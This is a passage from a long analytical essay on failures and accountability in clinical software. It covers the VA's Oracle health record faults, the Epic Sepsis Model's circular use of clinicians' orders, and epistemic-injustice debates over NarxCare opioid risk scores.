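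In December 2021, VA staff sent details of the harms to the executive director of the office in charge of the new system, and Remy forwarded material about the queue to the same person. Four months later, the executive director told Congress that he or she did not believe there was "any evidence that it has harmed any patients".

VA's Secretary, Denis McDonough, also said that spring that he knew of no harm, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Watchdog reveals flaw in Cerner computer system caused nearly 150 cases* (2022). He promised to halt the rollout if safety experts found that it increased the risk to veterans. The newspaper had obtained a draft of VA OIG's report, which dated Remy's first briefing on the harms to October 2021, before the hearing. The published report gives November. McDonough may have been telling the truth if Remy, his deputy, had not told him about the harms. In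 that case, the person who had promised to act on the information did not have it. VA went on to start the system at more hospitals in 2022.

Remy answered that by December 2021 the problem was well known and VA had procedures to deal with it. That may explain why he felt no urgency about the queue, but not the testimony, because members of Congress could not weigh harms that nobody had told them about.

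Officials also described the repairs too favourably. Remy wrote that VA had taken "immediate action" once it became aware of the backlog. VA OIG answered with dates:

- 28 October 2020: a technician reports lost orders.
- September 2021: Cerner removes the unmatched locations.
- February 2022: Cerner adds an alert for doctors.
- March 2022: VA staff can list the queue's contents themselves.

On 23 June 2022 the executive director met VA OIG to discuss the draft, and said that the work was complete and the queue averaged 28 orders. VA OIG had checked that morning and found 522. Case (2022), in *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, repeated both figures to Congress the following month. The figures may conflict less than they seem to, because Remy's letter gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone, which had only 5 orders on the day of the meeting, while VA OIG had counted orders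 at six medical centres. If both are right, Spokane had learned to manage its queue and more than 500 orders were waiting at hospitals that had recently switched.

The Spokesman-Review's *Washington lawmakers outraged after watchdog reports* (2022) describes how two senior officials also gave VA OIG incorrect training figures. They said 89% of employees had passed a proficiency test on the new system, when the true figure was 44%. VA OIG concluded that the officials had been careless but had not meant to mislead it.

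### Wrong drug codes

A second failure that gave staff no warning began on the same day as the first and took far longer to find. VA gives every medicine a code. When a patient received a prescription at a hospital with the new system, the software sent the medicine's code to a shared database. Hospitals still using VistA used these codes to check new prescriptions for dangerous interactions, duplicates and allergies. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) found that a programming error had been corrupting the codes of prescriptions filled by VA's mail-order pharmacy, which handles about 80% of outpatient medicines. Some wrong codes dated from October 2020. Staff at a VistA hospital noticed the error on 31 March 2023.

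Oracle corrected the software a week later, but the wrong codes already in the database remained. VA decided to wait for the affected prescriptions to expire, which would take until April 2024. In the meantime, the records of about 120,000 patients were unreliable. Oracle had tested whether data reached the database from the new system, but not whether the data were still correct when a VistA hospital retrieved them.

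If a doctor at one of those hospitals prescribed a drug and saw no interaction warning, the check might have found no interaction in VA's records, or a wrong code might have made the check unreliable. The screen looked the same in both cases. An experienced doctor at UCSF could learn that most alerts were false, but doctors at the VA hospitals had no alert to learn from. When VA OIG published its findings, VA still had not told the patients that they were at risk.

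Related faults did affect patients. The Spokesman-Review's *House panel questions VA plan to launch long-stalled computer system in Illinois* reports Case's example of a veteran at a residential treatment centre who went five days without a critical medicine because a prescription in the new system was not visible in VistA.

### The return of the system in 2026

VA stopped introducing the system at new hospitals in April 2023 and spent most of the next three years trying to fix it at the hospitals already using it. By 1 August 2025, the system had played a role in more than 4,600 cases of harm, including six deaths, according to internal VA data reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Leaders of VA health record program tell lawmakers system is on track* (2025). These figures cover every kind of fault in the system, and playing a role in harm doesn't necessarily mean causing it.

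Deployments resumed in April 2026 at four hospitals in Michigan. By the end of October, the system was running at 19 sites, 13 of them new that year. VA plans to add 26 more in 2027 and reach all 170 by 2031. In a speech on 9 November reported by MeriTalk (2026), a trade publication on government technology, the current Deputy Secretary, Paul Lawrence, said that VA now monitored order queues more closely so that requests would not go unnoticed, and that there had been "no critical patient safety issues" since the 2026 launches.

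This is encouraging, and even some of the programme's critics in Congress agree that the year's launches went far better than the earlier ones. But "critical" is not a grade on VA's scale of harm, which runs from minor to catastrophic. Of the 149 adverse events in the unknown queue review, 147 were moderate or minor, so an official could perhaps have described that period in similar words. It is also early, since the hospitals in Cleveland and Anchorage had been using the system for just over two weeks when Lawrence spoke, and VA began its harm review in Spokane eight months after the switch.

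MeriTalk's *Congress Grills Oracle Over VA Health Record Costs and Patient Safety* (2026) reports that Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health business, told a House hearing on 19 November that the company had not so far identified the system as the root cause of any safety incident at the 2026 sites. She added that reviews still open might do so. According to FedScoop's *A ‘signal’ to government contractors*, a member of Congress asked her how many patient safety tickets were more than 90 days old. Verma could not give an exact number but estimated between 1,000 and 1,800. She also said that tickets were resolved within weeks if not days, which cannot be true of those more than 90 days old.

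Outside auditors have not yet been able to confirm VA's account. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has made 18 recommendations about the system since 2020. GAO (2026) found that VA had not fully carried out 14 of them by August. Eleven were still open at the time of a Senate hearing on 18 November. ExecutiveGov's August list of recommendations includes an independent assessment of how the system performs in use and measures of the quality of transferred patient data. Either might help to catch another silent failure before a patient has to ask about a missing scan.

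After VA raised the ceiling on the contract from about $10 billion to nearly $27 billion, Oracle agreed to attend a House hearing on 2 September about the programme's cost, but then withdrew. The committee therefore voted 19–0 to subpoena Larry Ellison, Oracle's executive chairman, and Mike Sicilia, its co-chief executive. According to MeriTalk's *Subpoenas Served to Oracle Leaders Over VA’s $27B EHRM Contract*, Sicilia had promised in 2022 to fix problems with performance or workflow "at our expense". When he appeared on 19 November, he denied breaking the promise, which he said applied to the original scope of the work. Neither he nor Verma could give a dollar figure for the costs Oracle had absorbed.

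Sicilia had told senators the day before that Cerner's "inadequate infrastructure" was partly to blame for the rising costs, according to FedScoop's *‘I’m not here to declare victory’*. In a presentation that the House committee later released, Oracle also blamed past VA leaders, who had "approved highly localized designs". Both explanations may be correct, but they place the fault with a company that no longer exists separately and with officials who have left, and a committee will find it difficult to get a full account from either. FedScoop's *Oracle breakdown of VA EHRM contract increase released by House panel*, published in early December, reported that Ellison was due to testify on 10 December.

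## A sepsis prediction model and what its alerts told clinicians

At the veterans' hospitals, information that doctors had entered never arrived. A program that predicts sepsis can fail differently, by giving doctors back what they had entered as if it were new. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic, which makes UCSF's record system, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

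### How a patient's record becomes an alert

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. It affects 1.7 million adults a year in the United States, and its early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, can look like those of other conditions, according to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids and try to start early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Treating everyone with a fever would also harm patients, so hospitals want to identify those with sepsis quickly.

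The first version of Epic's model used logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Its developers took past records from three health care organisations and worked out how much weight each item of data should carry. For a new patient, a model of this kind adds up the weighted items and converts the total into a risk:

- z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …
- risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Each x is an item from the record and each b is its weight. Some items describe the patient's body, such as temperature, and others describe what clinicians have done. For example, Epic's first version included antibiotics among its predictors.

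The program recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and reports it on a scale from 0 to 100. Clinicians get an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital chose. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, an operations committee set the threshold at six, within Epic's recommended range of five to eight.

### The first independent test

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 and compared the scores with what had happened to the patients:

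- Stays with sepsis: 2,552
- Stays with an alert: 6,971, or 18% of the total
- Stays with sepsis and an alert: 843, or 33% of those with sepsis
- Stays with sepsis and no alert: 1,709, or 67%
- Share of alerts that were correct: 843 ÷ 6,971 = about 12%

Researchers usually sum up such a model's performance with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan team measured 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's own documents, and other data the company had reported with health systems, put the figure at 0.76 to 0.83.

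Epic replied that the team had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before it uses the model. It said a threshold of six suited a rapid response team that wanted to "cast a wide net", and that a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms for doctors and ward nurses. A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, but it cannot catch more patients with sepsis, and the model had missed two-thirds of them at a threshold of six.

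The Michigan team and Epic also drew opposite conclusions from the same number. Of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The Michigan team pointed out that this was only 7% of all patients with sepsis, while Epic told TechTarget that clinicians might otherwise have missed these patients. Both were right about the number, and 183 patients in less than a year at one health system is not trivial. But staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged patients to find each of them, and nobody knows how often they would have acted on the alert.

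Singh thought the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which he called imprecise, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A hospital normally bills for sepsis only if a clinician has diagnosed it. A model tested against billing codes therefore scores higher when it agrees with clinicians, even about patients they were already treating.

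Results elsewhere varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments in Texas. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (University of Michigan IHPI) describes research that found the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

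### Circular information

A second Michigan team examined how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians suspected it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The team took four kinds of order as signs of suspicion: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria) and a lactate measurement (a blood test that helps show how ill the patient is). They recalculated the model's accuracy using only scores from before certain moments.

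| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looked excellent over the whole stay, but it was no better than chance at the only time when it could have given clinicians new information. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspected that some of the data the model used "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order enters the record and raises the score, and the doctor then gets an alert for a condition they already suspected.

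The Epic model's reliance on clinicians explains only part of the fall in its AUROC, because prediction is also harder earlier in a stay, when the record contains less. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model of their own that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model's fall shows how much harder the earlier task is, that difficulty accounts for 0.09 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15, and reliance on clinicians for perhaps 0.06. The scoring method may also have contributed, because the researchers gave each patient the highest score reached before the cut-off, and a patient for whom nobody ordered anything had until discharge to reach a high one. Whatever caused the fall, a fair test of the model as an early warning has to start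 before the first order, and the model failed that test.

The circularity matters because people treat an alert as a second opinion. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that her patient has sepsis. If an independent test that flags 80% of septic patients and 20% of the others comes back positive, she should raise her estimate to about 63%. But if the alert sounded only because she had ordered antibiotics, it is no evidence of sepsis and her estimate should stay at 30%. The alert looks the same on her screen in either case. The nurse in San Francisco made a similar mistake in treating the barcode scan as a second opinion.

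A missing alert may do more harm. A patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis has no cultures or antibiotics in the record, so the model is less likely to raise the score. A doctor reassured by the low score is relying on colleagues not having worried yet. A review committee can also misread the record after a death. It may take an alert at 2:00 for an independent warning from the model unless someone checks whether the doctor had already ordered a blood culture at 1:30.

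Epic answered that hospitals using the same model in practice had published good results. In the most striking study, a hospital compared deaths before and after it introduced alerts based on the score, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues consider that study open to serious bias, because it identified patients through billing codes and staff watching for sepsis may diagnose milder cases, which lowers the average death rate. The result still has some value, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion could inform the nurse who has to give the antibiotics, and so speed up treatment. But the alert would then be a messaging system, and a hospital could build a more accurate one by telling the nurse what the doctor had ordered.

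### The revised model and its rivals

In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can train on its own records. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had adopted the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

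Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, and the new one was better at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's. Most of the circularity also seems to be gone. When they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the new version was right, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign.

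The definition of sepsis still depends on clinicians, however. The study used a common research definition, Sepsis-3, and counted an infection only if a patient had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everybody overlooked, and who never got that treatment, therefore counts as a patient without sepsis. An alert for him would be scored as a false alarm, and the absence of one as a success, so the study can't measure how well the model detects sepsis in the patients who most needed a second opinion. The alerts were also live during the study, so some may have prompted the cultures that later helped count them as correct, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

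Dutta and colleagues avoided this last problem by hiding the new model's scores from clinicians while it ran at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. On 198,494 visits it reached an AUROC of 0.89. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, it flagged 21% of all visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Of its alerts, 11% were correct, and the median warning was 3.4 hours. Their discussion reports no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their results are mixed. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75, although a measure that gives more weight to correct alerts rose.

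A few hours' warning is also less useful if the official onset comes late. *Sepsis-3* onset is a research convention. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before that onset. Sepsis is presumably easier to spot in a written case than on a busy ward, but a warning 3.4 hours before the official onset may still come after a good doctor would have begun treatment.

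A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count its alerts. Most evaluate one score per patient, the highest of the stay, but a nurse has to decide whether to act on a single score at a particular moment. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, the new model's AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction, and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. These shares are low largely because sepsis is uncommon among the patients being scored, and the same base-rate effect causes many other kinds of false alarms in hospitals.

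Wong and colleagues note that several competing models have better reported figures than Epic's new model, including COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Duke University's Sepsis Watch. They also note that Epic's model does better than the simple bedside scores many hospitals use. The rankings mean little while each team tests on its own patients. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC of Epic's new model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 on the same visits, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Neither of the two 2026 studies was designed to measure whether the new version saves lives.

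### Nurses between the model and the doctor

Duke instead delivered alerts from its model, Sepsis Watch, by phone. Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team watched the risk scores of patients in the emergency department and called the doctor about those at high risk. The doctor then decided what to do. Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the system in *Repairing Innovation* (2020).

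Elish and Watkins found that the nurses did a good deal of work to make the alerts usable, most of it unrecorded. They looked through the patient's chart before calling, judged when a busy doctor could listen, and found ways to pass on the model's prediction without seeming to question the doctor's judgment. In Epic's terms, Duke had a rapid response team to handle alerts from a model set to flag many patients. Doctors could also ask the nurse why a patient looked worrying, which they couldn't do with a pop-up.

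If a patient died of untreated sepsis after a doctor dismissed an alert from Epic's model, the log would contain the doctor's name. She could fairly point out that 88% of the alerts at Michigan were wrong, but she would still have to explain why she thought this one was. If the model had sent no alert, the log would be empty. The lack of an alert is a fairly good excuse for a doctor whose hospital never told her that the model misses two septic patients in three, but a poor one if she knew. The committee that chose the alert threshold should also answer for the death, because it could have foreseen when it chose six that the model would miss some patients. It probably won't have to, because a review of one death tends to begin with the people who saw the patient.

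At Duke, the same death could have more explanations. If the nurse saw a high score and decided not to call the doctor, she made the kind of clinical judgement she was trained to make and could be asked to defend it. The doctor would have a good excuse, because he never knew. If she called and he disagreed, the decision was his, and he made it with better information than a pop-up would have given him. But if nobody wrote down the call, a committee would have only his word against hers, and she has less standing in the hospital. The nurse could then end up in the crumple zone, blamed for not pressing a doctor she could not give orders to.

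Passing warnings through a nurse also adds a step that can fail. I still expect fewer useful warnings to be lost this way than in a stream of pop-ups, provided the hospital records the calls and gives the nurses time to make them.

### What a clinician needs to know about the model

It is fair to hold a clinician accountable for using a model only if she could have known enough about it to use it well. Philosophers and doctors disagree about what counts as knowing enough.

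One view is that a doctor needs to know the model's reasoning, at least for the patient in front of her. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) discusses a well-known model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The asthmatic patients had died less often because hospitals gave them more intensive care, so the model's prediction reflected the effect of treatment rather than low risk. The sepsis model had a similar flaw, and a line on the screen reading "score rose after antibiotic order" would have let a doctor discount the alert at once.

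Epic said that administrators could see the first version's full formula and inputs, but that does little to help a doctor at the bedside. Explanations of more complex models often come from a second program that interprets the first, so the doctor has to trust both. Theunissen and Browning also warn that a clear explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

The philosopher Alex John London thinks measured accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors have long used treatments without fully understanding how they work, and he argues that patients suffer when explanations take priority over careful testing. A doctor who knows that 12% of alerts on her ward are correct can decide how much attention to give one, even if she doesn't know how the program calculates the score.

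But the figure has to come from her own hospital. To catch 60% of septic patients, the new Epic model had to be set to a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. Accuracy also changes over time. University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that nurses at Michigan Medicine found the number of sepsis alerts untenable during the first wave of the pandemic.

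No single doctor can measure any of this, so the duty falls on the hospital. An editorial published with the 2021 study compared the work to adapting national clinical guidelines to local patients, which hospitals already pay clinicians to do. But many hospitals install prediction models without testing them. Small hospitals may lack the staff to test them, and Conteh and colleagues list such differences in capacity among the gaps in American rules.

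A basic check of the alerts needn't be large. If a hospital reviews a random sample of 200 alerts and finds that 24 were correct, the true share of correct alerts is probably between about 8% and 17%. Finding the patients the model missed takes more work, because someone has to review the records of people who never had an alert.

Theunissen and Browning argue that neither a model's reasoning nor its accuracy means much without an institutional explanation, which is an account of who built the system and why, which patients the builders tested it on, how clinicians helped to design it and who checks it for failures. They borrow a comparison from Nissenbaum, who observed that patients accept a surgical consent form because they already trust the training, licensing and oversight behind it. They also cite a Google program that detected eye disease with about 90% accuracy on good photographs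 but could not read many of the blurred or badly lit ones that nurses took in clinics.

The sepsis model supports their argument. A doctor would have learned more about an alert from knowing that Epic used antibiotics as a predictor and billing codes to define sepsis than from knowing the AUROC. One objection is that an institution's reassuring account of itself can be wrong. Epic had documents reporting good accuracy, and it took outsiders with access to patient records to show that the model did much worse at Michigan. Federal rules now require some disclosure about predictive models, but a developer's disclosure does not replace a local test.

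A bedside doctor probably needs only a little from each view. She should know how often alerts that come before anyone suspects sepsis are right on wards like hers, how many cases the model misses, whether her own orders raise the score, and whom to tell when the score seems wrong. It is then fair to ask her why she ignored an alert or relied on the absence of one. If she lacks this information, she is in much the same position as John with his treadmill button, and the hospital that switched the model on untested is closer to the person who did not read the warning.

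## Opioid risk scores and patients who are not believed

Doctors who doubt a sepsis alert can order a blood test, but no such test exists for pain. They therefore depend heavily on what the patient says when deciding whether to prescribe opioids, strong painkillers that can cause addiction. In the United States, they may also have a computer's estimate of the risk that the patient will misuse the drug. The dominant program for these estimates is NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health (formerly Appriss).

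Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, recounts the case of Kathryn, a young woman whose story the journalist Maia Szalavitz had reported in *Wired*. Kathryn has endometriosis, which causes her severe abdominal pain that she could mostly control with opioids. In July 2020 she went to hospital in severe pain, and staff gave her opioids. A few days later they discharged her while she was still unwell, remarking that she might not be aware of "how high some risk scores are in your chart". Her gynaecologist stopped treating her because of the score, and pharmacies turned her away.

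Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs. She eventually worked out that her score was high because she had sick pets that needed strong medicines. Presumably the database listed their prescriptions under her name. But she found no way to clear her record, and other doctors kept refusing to prescribe what she needed.

### What the score is for and what goes into it

Since the 1990s, prescription drug monitoring programmes have kept electronic databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. There is a good public-health case for them. Without a shared database, a doctor may know only about the prescriptions that he and his colleagues wrote. If three doctors each prescribe a safe dose to the same patient, the total may be enough to kill her, whether she is misusing the drugs or hasn't realised the danger.

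NarxCare turns this information into a score, which can spare a doctor from working through a long list of prescriptions. Bamboo Health states that its scores and reports are "intended to aid, not replace, medical decision making" and that nobody should use them as the sole justification for giving or refusing a medicine.

The doctor gets the score without an explanation of how the program arrived at it, because the company treats the formula as its property. Pozzi takes her list of the inputs from an article by the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva. Some of them can indicate "doctor shopping", which means visiting several doctors to collect more of a drug than any one of them would prescribe. They can also mislead:

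| Item on Oliva's list | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|
| Long journey to a doctor or pharmacy | The patient may live in a rural area |
| Several doctors or prescribers | A complicated illness may need several specialists |
| How the patient pays for medicines | The patient may have little or no insurance |
| History of sexual abuse or other trauma | Women report abuse, and seek help for it, more often than men |
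| Criminal record | Police watch some minority groups more closely |

Pozzi also complains that the company does not reveal its data sources. If that is true, outsiders cannot be sure that every item on the list counts towards a patient's score, or how much each one counts.

Drawing on Szalavitz, she writes that outsiders can neither reproduce the scores nor validate them. It may well be impossible to reproduce them without the formula, but a hospital might still be able to validate them by comparing them with what happened to its patients, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. It would be harder, though, to establish who had misused a drug than who had had sepsis.

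Oliva makes a more serious complaint about how these programmes measure success. They count a fall in opioid prescriptions as a success, even when it comes from refusing to treat patients such as Kathryn. NarxCare does not assess whether patients end up in less pain or better health.

### Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice

Pozzi thinks Kathryn suffered a wrong beyond the pain and the loss of treatment. Pozzi describes it using the work of the philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is about wrongs done to people as knowers.

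Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a listener gives a speaker less credibility because of a prejudice about her social identity. A doctor commits it if he takes a woman's report of pain less seriously because he believes that women exaggerate. She may go without treatment as a result, but on Fricker's view he has wronged her even if she gets it. He has treated her as a source of information, like an X-ray or a blood sample, when she was trying to be an informant, someone who can tell others what she knows.

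Hermeneutical injustice concerns the concepts people need to understand and explain their experiences. Before doctors recognised postnatal depression as an illness, women who had it often felt ashamed of failing as mothers and had no name for what was wrong. Sometimes the concept exists but fits badly. Fricker's example is the narrator of Edmund White's novel *A Boy's Own Story*, who does not recognise himself in what 1950s society says about homosexuality. She holds that no individual commits this kind of injustice, because it comes from the concepts a whole society shares. If she is right, a forum trying to hold someone accountable for it would have nobody to question.

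### Does the score make doctors disbelieve patients?

Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, argues that opioid scores lead to testimonial injustice. Her argument has roughly these steps:

1. If an illness has no visible sign, as is often the case with chronic pain, a doctor has to decide how far to believe the patient, and looks for signs that she is trustworthy.
2. Doctors treat the risk score as one of these signs.
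3. The score is a poor guide to whether an individual patient is honest. It rests on correlations across a population, and neither the doctor nor the patient can check it.
4. A doctor who gives the patient's word less weight because of the score therefore does so without good reason.
5. This is a testimonial injustice, and it falls hardest on groups that already have trouble getting doctors to believe them.

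She accepts that a doctor who has a valid reason to think a patient is lying can disregard what the patient says without doing the patient an injustice.

The evidence for the second step comes mostly from interviews. Clinicians told Leichtling and colleagues that they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying monitoring reports unless the condition was acute and verifiable. Hildebran and colleagues spoke to a clinician who kept the report secret from patients as far as possible and called the situation "a cat and mouse thing". Another described leaving the room to fetch the report and then confronting patients who seemed to be lying. These clinicians evidently trusted the report more than the patient. But Pozzi does not show that an algorithm had scored these patients, and a plain list of prescriptions might have made the clinicians just as suspicious.

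Some doctors may also turn patients away more out of fear than disbelief. A doctor can lose his licence if the authorities label him an overprescriber, and in some states the database may automatically alert health or law-enforcement agencies to suspicious prescribing. A doctor might believe everything Kathryn said and still turn her away to protect himself. That would also be a wrong, but not a testimonial injustice, because he would not have found her any less credible.

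The third step depends on how accurate the score is. All medical tests rely on what happened to other people, so the score's use of population data can't be the whole objection to it. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients who ask for opioids are misusing them, and a score flags 80% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950.

- Flagged and misusing opioids: 40
- Flagged but not misusing them: 95
- Share of flags that are correct: 40 ÷ 135 = about 30%

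A flag would raise the chance of misuse from 5% to 30%, which is a good reason to ask the patient questions. But 95 of the 135 flagged patients would be telling the truth if they denied misusing opioids, so a doctor who took the flag as proof of lying would be wrong about most of them. As with sepsis alerts, doctors need the real figures for their own patients.

### Does the score redefine misuse?

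Pozzi's argument about hermeneutical injustice sets three conditions, and she thinks opioid scores meet them all.

1. The program has an unearned authority over meaning. Its inputs and cut-offs settle what counts as a high risk of misuse, and doctors and patients can't revise them. A doctor who interprets a CT scan also has authority, but she has earned it through training and experience.
2. This authority makes it harder for doctors and patients to understand the situation and talk about it. The patient may not know that there is a score, and the doctor cannot explain it.
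3. The result puts patients at a disadvantage, especially those from groups that already face stigma.

Pozzi calls the combination "automated hermeneutical appropriation". Medicine has an accepted definition of addiction, but software can classify a patient as high-risk on quite different grounds, without human oversight. Fricker's remedy for hermeneutical injustice is a listener who makes a special effort to understand. Pozzi thinks this is inadequate here because the doctor who should be listening also relies on the score.

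She is right that the label on a score can suggest more than the data support. Epic's sepsis model had a similar weakness, since its developers had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. But an opioid risk score predicts addiction rather than defining it, so a doctor can know what addiction is and still read a high score as a sign of it, perhaps wrongly. Kathryn also had the concepts she needed. She knew all along that she was not addicted, and although the hospital sent her away without a proper explanation, she later worked out why the score was wrong. Her problem by then was that she couldn't get anyone to correct it.

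The phrase "without human oversight" also needs qualifying. Pozzi recognises that developing such a score involves choosing what to count, how heavily to weigh it and where to set the cut-off. If people at the company made those choices, someone could ask them for their reasons, whereas Fricker's account of hermeneutical injustice would not identify anyone to ask.

In *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, Pozzi and Durán (2024) make the stronger claim that these programs are in practice replacing medical decisions and that nobody can contest them. Kathryn's experience fits this, but her case and a few sets of interviews do not show how common such experiences are.

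### Objections and replies

In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, Burns objects that almost all of Pozzi's criticisms apply to human doctors too. Pozzi herself cites research showing that Black patients often get too little treatment for pain because of false beliefs about how much they can endure. Nobody can directly examine a doctor's thinking to find the bias behind one refusal. Burns thinks a well-made program could correct such prejudices, because it would treat like cases alike and researchers could examine it.

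A 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, as Pozzi describes it in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (2024), gives some support to both sides. The study examined a program, widely used in the United States, that identified patients who needed extra care and used their past medical costs as a measure of need. Black patients had often had less access to care, so they had cost less, and the program wrongly rated them as less sick. No single prejudiced doctor could have affected so many people. But researchers traced the bias to one bad choice of measure, and a doctor's prejudice would be much harder to trace.

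Burns considers a program rigorous only if people can question it at least as fully as they would expect to question a person doing the same job, and he admits that current opioid scores may not meet this standard. NarxCare fails it as long as its formula is secret. His argument is therefore a good defence of a score that somebody might build, but not of the one Kathryn's doctors used.

Gillett (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, a commentary from psychiatry, accuses Pozzi of idealising ordinary medicine. In her reply, Pozzi agrees that doctors often disbelieve patients unfairly even without software, but sees two differences. One is scale, which she also stresses in BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve* (2023). A patient who meets one prejudiced doctor may find a fairer one, but Kathryn had the same score wherever she went. The other is that doctors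 have little chance to overrule the score with independent evidence. This second point is less convincing, because nothing in the software stops a doctor from asking a patient about her prescriptions.

Pozzi also answers Nguyen, a commentator who thought she had neglected automation bias. She replies that even a doctor with a critical attitude to the score would find it extremely hard to go against it, because the law requires doctors to "observe" its recommendations. Her own article on testimony supports a weaker claim. It reports that 13 states require clinicians to consult the monitoring records, which is different from requiring them to obey the records, and that clinicians in other states check only cases that seem suspicious. Doctors do face pressure, but it seems to come mainly from what may happen to them if they prescribe.

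The newest objection is about evidence. In *Privilege Under Review*, Hummel (2026) points out that testimonial injustice as Fricker defines it requires prejudice, a judgement that resists contrary evidence because of some emotional investment. A doctor who trusts a computer too much may have no prejudice against the patient. This may be a bad mistake, but in Hummel's view it is not clearly an epistemic injustice. Pozzi can reply that institutions sometimes exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to, an idea she takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Hummel wants evidence for structural claims of this kind too, and also questions whether human control over AI requires epistemic justice.

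He adds that people sometimes deserve less credibility. Airline passengers care very much about their safety, but a pilot does them no injustice by ignoring their advice on how to fly. If researchers had properly validated a score, a doctor might be right to give it more weight than a patient's word. Avoiding the score because of a suspicion of injustice could then deprive patients of its benefits.

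Kathryn knew more about her own drug use than anyone else did, so the comparison with passengers does not suit her. But people who misuse opioids also deny it, so a bare denial gave her doctor only weak evidence. An explanation that the prescriptions were for her pets would have been much stronger, because the doctor could have checked it with the vet. Although a good score may justify doubting a patient's denial, the doctor still has no justification for refusing to hear an explanation.

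### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

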